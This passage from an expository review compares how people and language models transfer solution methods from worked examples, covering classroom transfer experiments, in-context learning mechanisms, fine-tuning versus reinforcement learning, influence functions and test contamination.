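School mathematics offers a case in which students did transfer a method without a hint. The algebra topic in Bassok and Holyoak's experiments was arithmetic progressions, sequences that grow by a fixed amount. The physics topic was motion with constant acceleration, in which speed grows by a fixed amount every second. The formulas have the same form:

final term = first term + (number of terms − 1) × common difference

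final speed = initial speed + time × acceleration

In the first experiment, six able ninth-grade students learned the algebra and six learned the physics. The next day, each group tried problems from the topic it had not studied. The algebra students used their new method on 72% of the physics problems. The physics students used theirs on only 10% of the algebra problems, and one student solved all of those. When asked how fast a tree's diameter was growing, she slowly worked out that the diameter was "like the beginning speed".

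Both groups still answered 94% of these problems correctly. The physics students used methods they already knew, such as adding the increases one at a time, which took them nearly twice as long on the problem that required the sum of a sequence. Marking only the answers would have missed the difference in transfer.

The marking also hid a flaw in the algebra students' work. In one problem, a train travels at 30 metres per second at the beginning of the third second and gains 5 metres per second every second, and the student must find its speed at the end of the ninth. One student treated the third to ninth seconds as seven terms and calculated 30 + 6 × 5 = 60. But seven full seconds pass between the two moments, so the correct speed is 30 + 7 × 5 = 65. Bassok and Holyoak gave credit for such answers because they classed using the wrong number of terms as a calculation slip. This student had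 recognised the right formula at once, but had not adapted it from separate terms to continuous time.

Bassok and Holyoak had expected algebra to transfer because textbooks illustrate it with many settings, such as savings, trees and theatre seats. Their second experiment showed that this variety was unnecessary. College students who learned progressions only from problems about money or numbers of people still used the method on 75% of the motion problems. Those who learned only from motion problems used it on 85% of the problems about money or people. Motion examples transferred well when taught as algebra but hardly at all when taught as physics. Students have probably learned from years of word problems that the setting of an algebra problem seldom matters, whereas they expect it to matter in physics.

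A third experiment supports this explanation. Algebra students who read a few pages about speed and acceleration just before the physics problems used the algebraic method on 35% of the problems, compared with 59% for students who had read something more general or hardly anything. So even when solvers know a method, whether they transfer it can depend on which details they think matter.

### Whether most people would fail a test of far transfer

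Unprompted transfer is so fragile that a test requiring it may be too hard for most people. Kilov (2026) makes this point in *Emergence is Overrated*, responding to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025). They argued that true intelligence does "more with less" by extending a few general ideas through analogy, and that a vast collection of specialised skills would not qualify. Kilov replies that human expertise is mostly such a collection.

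The evidence includes Gick and Holyoak's 20% and studies of experts. The number of keyhole operations surgeons had performed did not predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Stronger bridge players found it harder than weaker ones to adapt when researchers changed the rules, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law. Kilov accepts that some experts do carry ideas from one field to another, but argues that experts more often look flexible because they have already met so many variations. If this kind of flexibility counts as intelligence in people, then an "archipelago" of specialised AI systems should count as general intelligence too.

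The experiments above support part of this argument. Most people did not use the general's story unprompted, a change of context removed the benefit of comparing two stories, and the physics students almost never saw the connection with algebra. But Kilov attributes the failures on the medical problem to a lack of subject knowledge, and the effect of the hint counts against that. The hint contained no medical information, yet the success rate was 92% with it and 20% without it, so participants already knew enough to apply the solution.

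Kilov could answer that recognising a type of problem is a form of knowledge, which experts acquire by practice. The students who reached 74% after a week had practised on three stories, about a fortress, a fire and an aquarium, but they applied the shared idea to a tumour. The algebra students likewise used one method for problems about savings and trains. These are modest cases of doing more with less, and ordinary students managed them after at most a few hours of teaching.

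The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that people seldom transfer a solution to a distant field without help. Someone who misses a distant analogy may lack the general procedure, or may have it and not realise that it applies. An assessor can help to tell these apart by repeating the test with a hint about which earlier problem is relevant. If the solver still fails, the difficulty lies in understanding the earlier solution or mapping it onto the new problem.

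Kilov's argument is also weaker against tests that stay close to the example, such as Florence's extra hour, because the solver can hardly miss the connection to the original problem. Even if few people pass tests of distant analogies, that would not excuse a person or a model for failing a test this similar to the example.

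## How a language model uses worked examples in its prompt

In-context learning does not change a model's weights, so anything the model gains from a worked example must come from the computation it performs on the prompt. Researchers have traced parts of this computation by inspecting and altering small open models. They have mostly used short examples, such as a country followed by its capital, so they know less about how models use full worked solutions.

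### From the example to the answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token and updates it in a series of layers:

new hidden state = old hidden state + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward network processes each hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Because each component adds its output to the hidden state, researchers can switch off a single head and see how the answer changes.

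Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If a prompt contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. To find B, it uses information from a head in an earlier layer, which records at each token what the previous token was. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identify induction heads by giving a model 50 random tokens twice in a row and looking for heads that, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time.

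This kind of copying could reproduce the fixed phrases of the typing solution. But after "Bob paints 1/", it would make 10 more likely, because 10 followed "Ann types 1/", and the right number is 12. To get 12, the model has to carry over how the fraction depends on the hours.

Function vectors come closer to this. A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital, which a small number of heads produce from the examples. Yin and Steinhardt find these heads in three steps:

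1. They run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. They replace one head's output with its average and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

A function vector represents a task, and adding it to a prompt without examples can make the model perform that task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the idea and reported that the most influential attention heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, and that only some of these heads were induction heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reported that the vectors tend to be active only at the token just before an answer, such as a colon.

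Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Switching off the function-vector heads sharply lowered accuracy on questions that followed ten examples. In models with more than a billion weights, switching off induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as switching off random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed on. Earlier researchers had credited induction heads with most in-context learning, largely because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than its accuracy on questions that follow examples.

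### Selecting a known task or learning a new one

When a model names capitals after seeing three examples, it is using knowledge of the capitals from pre-training, and the examples only indicate which task to perform. Learning a new procedure from the examples is different, but it can lead to the same right answer.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels on the examples in a prompt with random ones. In a task such as judging film reviews, some positive reviews would then be labelled "negative". Accuracy barely fell in any of the 12 models tested, including GPT-3. The examples still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. Later that year, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reported that accuracy was sensitive to wrong labels in some settings.

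Reversed labels are a better test than random labels of whether a model can learn from examples. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", a model that learns the mapping gives a new review the opposite of its usual label, while a model that selects the familiar task gives the usual one. Random labels can't show whether a model is able to learn, because a model that can already judge reviews does best by ignoring the labels.

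The 2025 results are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot reverse their labels. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), in-context learning alone also did very poorly with reversed labels, and fine-tuning did better. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models improved with reversed examples, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights. Part of the disagreement may be because some improvement is easier to achieve than a full reversal.

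Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, link task recognition and task learning to particular attention heads. One set of heads steers the output towards the possible labels, and another favours the correct label among them. Induction heads overlap mainly with the first set, so they seem to contribute more to recognising the possible labels than to identifying the correct one.

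Researchers can also choose tasks that a model cannot do without examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses only tasks on which the model scores at chance when given no examples, so any success must depend on the examples.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, controlled prior knowledge completely by training small transformers from scratch, in one experiment on rolls of biased dice. A model that selects among the dice from its training should weight each one by how well it fits the rolls so far:

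P(next roll) = Σ P(next roll | die k) × P(die k | rolls so far)

Suppose training included only two dice, equally often. The first lands on six 50% of the time and the second 10%, and the other faces of each die are equally likely. A new die then gives 30 sixes in 100 rolls. The first die is over a thousand times more likely than the second to produce these rolls, so the formula gives a six a probability of about 50% on the next roll. A model that has learned to estimate probabilities by counting would predict about 30%.

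Yan and colleagues found that one model could handle both familiar and new dice. When the dice were familiar, its hidden states were mixtures of the vectors for dice from its training. It handled new dice using a nearly separate part of its hidden states, but it learned to do this only if its training included enough different dice.

In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic in which symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next, so the models had to work out each symbol's meaning from the other equations in the prompt instead of memorising it. The models achieved near-perfect accuracy and also solved problems from unfamiliar groups, which are sets of elements with one operation for combining them. One of their strategies was to recognise the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition.

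### Learning that 3 + 3 = 7

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested whether ordinary language models could learn a new rule from examples in the prompt. Their prompts contained sums like 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3. Normal addition gives 6, but a model that has learned to add 1 to each sum answers 7. In the main accuracy test, the right answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not copy it. All six models learned the rule to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

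Ye and colleagues traced the computation in another model, Gemma-2 9B. Its early layers appear to work out the normal sum. At each example's answer, one group of attention heads detects that the answer differs from the normal sum, such as 3 instead of 2. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves this difference and makes the next number up more likely. With 16 examples, the model got 86% of the unusual sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with their outputs from normal addition, the model returned to normal addition every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

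The model could presumably already add two numbers and add one to a result, so it learned from the prompt to combine the two steps. It did much worse when the extra step applied only under certain conditions. In base-8 addition, a column carries at 8 instead of 10. The sum 60 + 16 is 76 in both base 8 and base 10, but 13 + 35 is 50 in base 8, not 48. After 32 examples, the model had largely failed to learn when to adjust the base-10 answer. It correctly left 93% of sums like the first unadjusted, but made the full adjustment in only 16% of sums like the second.

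### Extracting a relation and applying it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied failures of transfer in prompts such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only analogies for which a model knew both facts but could not find the answer without the first pair. The hidden states at "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" contained information about the author and the book whether or not the model answered correctly, but the researchers could read out the relation "author of" much more often when the answer was correct.

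The researchers then tried two ways to correct the errors. Replacing the first pair with one that had worked in another analogy with the same relation corrected 32 to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. For the remaining errors, they copied the hidden state from the second item, here "Jane Austen", to the word "as". This corrected 26 to 38% of them, though the researchers reported only the result for the best combination of layers. Some models therefore extract the relation but fail to pass it to the position where it is needed.

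Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to extract a relation and can usually apply it once they have a cue. Gick and Holyoak's results are consistent with this account of people, since most participants could use the general's story after the hint.

The models also had to pair a story with an analogous one rather than one that merely used similar words. When they chose correctly, the hidden states for corresponding parts of the two analogous stories, such as water and air or a house and lungs, tended to match. When they chose wrongly, the first story's hidden states were often closer to those of the story with similar words.

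### When a full solution misleads

*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested how full worked solutions in the prompt affect five models that reason at length before they answer. For each question from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the researchers added similar problems to the prompt, with solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Adding one solved problem reduced accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and adding three reduced it by up to 35%.

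In one case, the example forbade certain adjacent pairs and listed them all. The new problem involved choosing chairs from a row, where two adjacent chairs were allowed but three consecutive chairs were not. The model could have reused the idea of listing the forbidden combinations, but it wrongly assumed that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. This resembles a student's mistake of using h for Florence's time as well as Ann's.

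Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model write down how the example differs from the new problem and which ideas carry over, then solve the new problem without seeing the example. GPT-4.1 solved 48% of the AIME problems this way, compared with 34% when it answered directly. Comparison also helped Catrambone and Holyoak's students, but the students mainly had trouble noticing that the stories were relevant, whereas these models relied on the example too much.

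### Examples that displace knowledge

Even examples that fit what a model knows can change how it solves a problem. For *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks, 12 in each of five fields. One task gives temperature readings from a cooling object and asks when it will reach 30°C. A solver has to recall Newton's law of cooling, use the readings to find the room temperature and the cooling rate, and then calculate the time.

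In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attempted 50 versions of each task without examples and 50 with ten examples. The examples gave measurements and answers but no steps, and they followed the same law as the test question. The researchers also ran two controls with full worked solutions, one using solutions to the same task and the other using solutions to sibling tasks from the same field.

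| Field | No examples | Answers without steps | Sibling tasks worked out | Same task worked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 99.7% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 85.6% | 99.4% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |

In an economics problem about two competing firms, GPT-5.2 derived the correct answer of 1481.5 without examples. With examples, it stopped partway through the derivation and estimated 1544.8 from two of the example answers. The researchers used another model to classify the written reasoning and found that, with examples, the share of answers derived from a scientific law fell in every field, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Accuracy in economics also fell for the three other models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.

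Jang and colleagues attribute the gain in geoscience to pattern-fitting that happened to work better than the model's weak knowledge. But the model probably learned something from the examples too. In one task, it subtracted a change in depth that it should have added, and the examples showed the right convention. Accuracy also rose from 54% to 72% among the geoscience answers that still relied on a law.

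The scores of about 99% measure copying, because the prompt contained the formula and every step needed for the test task. Following those steps didn't require recalling the law or understanding why it applied. The differences between fields also almost disappeared. The score in geoscience, which was only 55% without help, came within about a point of the score in economics.

The sibling solutions contained reasoning but no procedure that the model could copy onto the test task. With these examples, accuracy was 62 to 86%. It was lower than without examples in three of the five fields, though the drops in chemistry and biology were small. Because the model was given no procedure for the test task, the lower scores don't show that it failed to transfer one. To test transfer, a researcher would have to show the model the right procedure and then change a condition that the procedure depends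 on.

### Following the example instead of the rule

Written instructions did not reliably get the model to use the scientific law again. When Jang and colleagues named the law above the ten unexplained examples, accuracy rose from 69% to 78% in geoscience, but fell from 73% to 68% in economics and from 73% to 48% in biology. An instruction not to fit a pattern had similar effects. Having the model state the formula before it saw the examples raised accuracy in economics only to 75%, compared with 88% without examples.

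This resembles LeFevre and Dixon's finding that most people follow an example when written instructions contradict it. But those people had to choose between two conflicting procedures, whereas Jang and colleagues named the same law that the examples used. GPT-5.2 could also solve most of the problems without help, while students in such experiments are usually still learning the procedure. And written rules can help students who also have an example, as they did in Reed and Bolstad's second experiment.

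### The same procedure in another form

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between isomorphic problems, but they trained the models instead of putting examples in the prompt. Their main task was planning. Suppose boiling water takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and cooking takes 2 but can't start until both are done. The shortest total time is 12 minutes, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. They wrote each problem in ordinary English, as a graph of the steps, and as Python code.

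They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on 1,364 problems in one form and tested them on all three. Training on graphs or code did not reliably improve performance in English. In one English problem, a model trained on graphs added up all the durations, which would give 17 minutes in the kitchen example.

Training on graphs first still helped with the English problems. The smallest model solved 78% of them after 40 training steps on graphs followed by 40 on English, compared with 70% after 80 steps on English alone. When the English training came first, the model solved only 43%. Lin and colleagues did not train larger models because those already performed reasonably well on the task, so the results may not apply to them.

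Lin and colleagues contrast the models with people, who can apply a procedure to a new form of problem after minimal exposure. Bassok and Holyoak's algebra students applied what they had learned to physics problems without any training in physics, although their physics students seldom applied what they had learned to algebra problems.

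## What training on worked examples leaves in a model

Training on worked examples changes a model's weights, so the effect lasts after the examples are gone. Lin and colleagues' models, for instance, applied something they had learned from graphs to problems written in English. But a model can retain a solution's wording, a step it can use in other problems, or some of each.

### How one update can do both

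Fine-tuning on solutions lowers the model's loss, which for a single token is −log of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "1/10" a probability of 1% at its place in the typing solution, the loss is 4.6. At 50% it is 0.7, and at 99% it is 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This list of sensitivities is the gradient, and the algorithm uses it to move every weight slightly:

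new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, raising one strengthens the phrase "Ann types 1/10", and raising the other strengthens the step from "N hours" to "1/N". Either change makes "1/10" more probable, so training on the typing solution raises both. When the model later has to write that Bob paints 1/12 of a house in an hour, only the second weight helps.

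The rest of the training data determines which weight ends up larger. A thousand work problems with different names and hours would all raise the second weight, but only one would raise the first. Repeating the typing solution a thousand times would instead raise both weights until the loss was almost zero and the model had little left to learn from it.

Language models can memorise training examples after very few repetitions. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions in three passes through the set. The loss dropped suddenly at the start of each new pass, first from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to below 0.2, and barely changed in between. This suggests that the model had memorised questions after seeing them only once or twice. In another run, the loss on unseen questions rose in the last pass because the model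 had become overconfident, but its accuracy on them kept improving despite the memorisation.

Repetition has a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through them 20 times. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems rose from 69% to 77%, while its rate on unseen problems stayed at about 72%.

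### Tracing an answer to its training documents

To find out what a document contributed to an answer, researchers could remove it, train the model again and compare the results. That is far too expensive for a large model, so they estimate the difference with influence functions. In simplified form, the influence of a document on an answer is

g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g(document) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the document more probable, and g(answer) is the same for the answer. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on all the training data curves in each direction, so its inverse reduces the contribution of changes that would sharply raise that loss. The score is positive if learning the document also makes the answer more probable.

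In the two-weight model, training on the typing solution changes both weights, so g(document) is (1, 1). The answer about Bob depends only on the second weight, so g(answer) is (0, 1). Ignoring H, the influence is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1. A document that changed only the weight for the phrase about Ann would have an influence of 0.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5 million passages from the pre-training data by their influence on each response.

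The researchers found the answer to 55% of the factual questions among the 500 most influential passages for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger. For the mathematics questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A passage that influenced a model's answer to one mathematics question tended to have a similar influence on its answers to others of the same type. Passages that gave the slope formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), or a program for calculating the slope were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger.

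For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in the sample but outside the top 500, so missing data doesn't fully explain why the mathematics answers ranked low. They could still have missed influential passages, because they ranked only a sample of the pre-training data and ignored later fine-tuning. Their scores also measure influence on the probability of a response, not on whether it is correct. To check whether influential documents also affect accuracy, the researchers removed them from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

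The result is good evidence that the models did not look up stored answers to these questions, but much weaker evidence that they used a general procedure. The slope formula is a solution template with four slots, and the questions of each type differed mainly in their numbers, so a model that had learned only the template would show the same pattern of influence.

Later researchers tested the role of procedures more directly by choosing what models train on. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reported that different kinds of algorithm-generated data improved different algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a short initial phase on this kind of data improved later training on ordinary text, code and mathematics. These experiments support the idea that models learn reusable operations from data. But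 they don't repeat the ranking by Ruis and colleagues, and their abstract sequences are unlike the web pages and textbooks where a model learns about slopes.

### Studying solutions compared with practising

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on solutions with reinforcement learning on checked answers by changing a rule after training. In their card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule.

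Suppose the cards are a king, a 6 and two 4s. Under the training rule, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24. Under the new rule, the same sum gives 27, so the model has to find another solution, such as (13 − 6) × 4 − 4. In a second task, navigation, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Both methods started from the same model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after some initial fine-tuning, and used equal amounts of computation.

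| Test with the changed rule | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of correct steps. Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning on every test, but the title overstates what it achieved. After this training, the model still failed about 85% of the card games under the new rule. In navigation from text, most of the difference between the methods arose because fine-tuning destroyed an ability the model already had.

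The results of reinforcement learning also depended on the amount of initial fine-tuning and the number of checking rounds. Without the initial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning failed completely on the card game, because the model's rambling responses contained nothing the checker could reward. After too much fine-tuning, it could not restore performance under the new rule. The model could revise its answer after each round of feedback from the checker. With ten rounds, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new card rule by 6 points, compared with only half a point with one round.

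*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorisation to prompts that never change. If a king counts as 10 in every training prompt, a model can reproduce the solutions without reading the rule. On the decision-making tasks in that study, fine-tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning once the training data had varied instructions and written reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) lists further problems with earlier comparisons, including short solutions, uneven quality and small or outdated models.

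Hou and colleagues, whose comparison with equal numbers of attempts appeared earlier, also varied the source of the solutions. A carefully mixed set worked much better than solutions from a larger model alone. With this mixture and equal numbers of attempts, fine-tuning generalised better than reinforcement learning. The content and variety of the training data therefore seem to matter more than the choice between the two methods.

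### Whether practice adds abilities

Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the model has already managed to produce, so it might only make existing abilities more reliable. To test this, researchers compare models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

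pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 99%. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The model is now more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

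Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than the original models with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across mathematics, programming and visual problems. On the Minerva science and mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

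With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

By contrast, a distilled model, fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, outperformed the original model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, the model trained on solutions gained new abilities, while the one trained through practice mainly became more reliable. This is almost the reverse of what the title of Chu and colleagues' paper suggests, although DeepSeek-R1 was a much stronger model than the one it taught.

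### What a falling pass@256 can hide

Chen and colleagues argue that a decline in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, and its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1. More training on the problem can barely raise that score, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, and therefore make the model less likely to solve other problems.

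Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. The researchers then trained only on problems the model had failed in all of eight attempts, which was possible because their method penalises each wrong attempt directly instead of comparing attempts with one another. This training raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, above the original model's level on the harder benchmarks.

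A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the original. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

A new ability is also harder to distinguish from a more reliable old one when a solution has many steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five in only 0.24% of attempts, by the same multiplication that Reed and Bolstad used for students' equations. If the success rate per step rises to 80%, the model completes all five in 33% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning makes previously unreachable solutions reachable by improving steps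 the model can already do.

### Controlled studies of what practice can add

Researchers seldom know which methods an ordinary model learned in pre-training. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reduced this problem by inventing an arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers and writing the solutions themselves. In calculation problems, the model applied a series of operations to a given number. In unknown-number problems, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

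Each written solution used either the forward method, which follows the operations in order and suits calculation, or the backward method, which undoes them from the end and suits finding an unknown. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on solutions with two to five operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows the model's accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

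| Methods in the written solutions | Calculation problems | Unknown-number problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97% → 99% | 11% → 11% |
| Backward only | 12% → 12% | 39% → 96% |
| Both | 64% → 97% | 27% → 94% |

The models trained on one method never developed a good way to solve the other type of problem. The model trained on both learned which method suited which problem, and also became better at the backward method. When the practice problems had only two to five operations, the two single-method models became slightly worse on longer problems.

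Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Their models had already learned individual functions that transform a string of characters. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions enabled the models to handle unseen combinations, including longer ones, while next-token training on the same data did not. Yuan and colleagues also argue that comparisons using pass@k miss such gains when the original model can already do the task fairly well.

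But Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that practice on chained problems helped only if the written solutions had included some simple chains. The results may differ depending on whether the model ever succeeds at the start. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model that practised chains of five string operations never got one right, so it received no reward. After brief fine-tuning on worked chains, only 77% of which were correct, it improved steadily with reinforcement learning.

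A model that practises a method successfully may not use it on harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model a function's code and an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. For example, if a function replaced each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 31 could come from 31, 36, 81 or 86. A solver can derive these digit by digit or try every two-digit string.

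After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 90% of problems with functions it had not trained on, and it used derivation in 85% of its responses. When the functions also changed the length of the string, accuracy fell to 6%. On this and two other harder sets, the model used derivation less than half the time. In many of its failures, it listed guesses until it ran out of tokens.

Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mixture of these problems and problems with only one possible input. This model did about as well as the first on familiar problems but much better on the harder sets, and it used derivation almost twice as often. As with Reed and Bolstad's students, scores on familiar problems did not reveal the difference. The one-input problems seem to have helped because they rewarded derivation more consistently. They were not clearly harder than the others, and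 they were less like the test problems, which required several inputs.

### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

A model trained on "A is B" may also fail to answer a question that requires "B is A". Berglund and colleagues reported this failure, often called the reversal curse, in 2023.

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compared how people and models learn the same facts. The facts came from an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Learners judged sentences such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" as true or false, but saw only neighbours in the ranking, with each pair's names always in the same order. The test then asked about people further apart or reversed the names. For example, if Lincoln is better than Einstein, then Einstein is worse than Lincoln.

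The researchers fine-tuned three models with 67 to 70 billion weights each, repeating the sentences 75 times. All three models were correct on every studied sentence, but their accuracy on reversed sentences was no better than chance. Of the 72 people, 54 learned the sentences well enough to continue, and those 54 averaged 86 to 90% on the whole test. The models did better overall when the sentences were in the prompt, but still not as well as the people.

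Next-token training is a plausible explanation. It makes "true" more probable after a particular sentence, but the model can learn this without representing the ranking. When the sentences are in the prompt, the model can use them after reading the question. This helps with facts like these, but the prompt isn't a better place for every kind of example. For instance, GPT-5.2 sometimes dropped a correct derivation when Jang and colleagues added examples to its prompt.

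Many of the most successful people had turned the separate sentences into a single ranked list without being told to. Those who relied on the separate sentences did worse, especially on pairs further apart in the ranking. The models could match the best people only when the researchers put a similar list in the prompt. Chi and colleagues found a similar difference among students, some of whom worked out reasons that the textbook had left out.

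The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can recall a fact perfectly and still fail completely on a question that follows directly from it. It used only a handful of sentences and models that are now old, so it doesn't show that current models fail at reversal in general. Pre-training may avoid some of these failures because it often presents the same relation in many forms.

### What an assessor can infer from a model's training

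Whether a model was trained by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning should change an assessor's expectations very little. Fine-tuning did badly when the instructions never varied and well when the data were varied, while reinforcement learning produced both the 90% and the 6% in Pang and Wang's study. A high score on training problems, or many passes through a small set, is no reason to expect transfer, because both are compatible with memorising.

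Variety in the training problems is better evidence of transfer, provided that it affects the solution. A model could solve a thousand typing problems that differ only in the names without learning how to handle different hours. If the hours, the starting point and the number of typists all varied, a fixed template would fail during training. An assessor should also expect more transfer if the model has seen several methods and practised choosing between them on problems that were hard but not too hard for it.

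If the training data include the change an assessor plans to test, the model will probably handle that change, but its success will be weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar conditions. The same was true of the students who had studied Jill and Barbara's audit. If the training data are secret, the assessor has to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers.

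## Testing with new problems of the same type

When a model solves a test problem, the answer may have been in its training data. To check for this, an assessor can first find out what the training data contained, then change the surface details of the problems and test the model again.

### Searching for the test in the training data

If a developer publishes its training data, an assessor can search it for the test problems. Developers run such searches themselves to remove contamination, usually by looking for shared strings of text. OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words when it trained GPT-3 and of 50 characters when it trained GPT-4. These searches find copies but miss rewordings. A web page about two pipes that fill a tank in 10 and 5 hours shares hardly any text with the problem about Ann and Florence, but its solution has the same steps and numbers.

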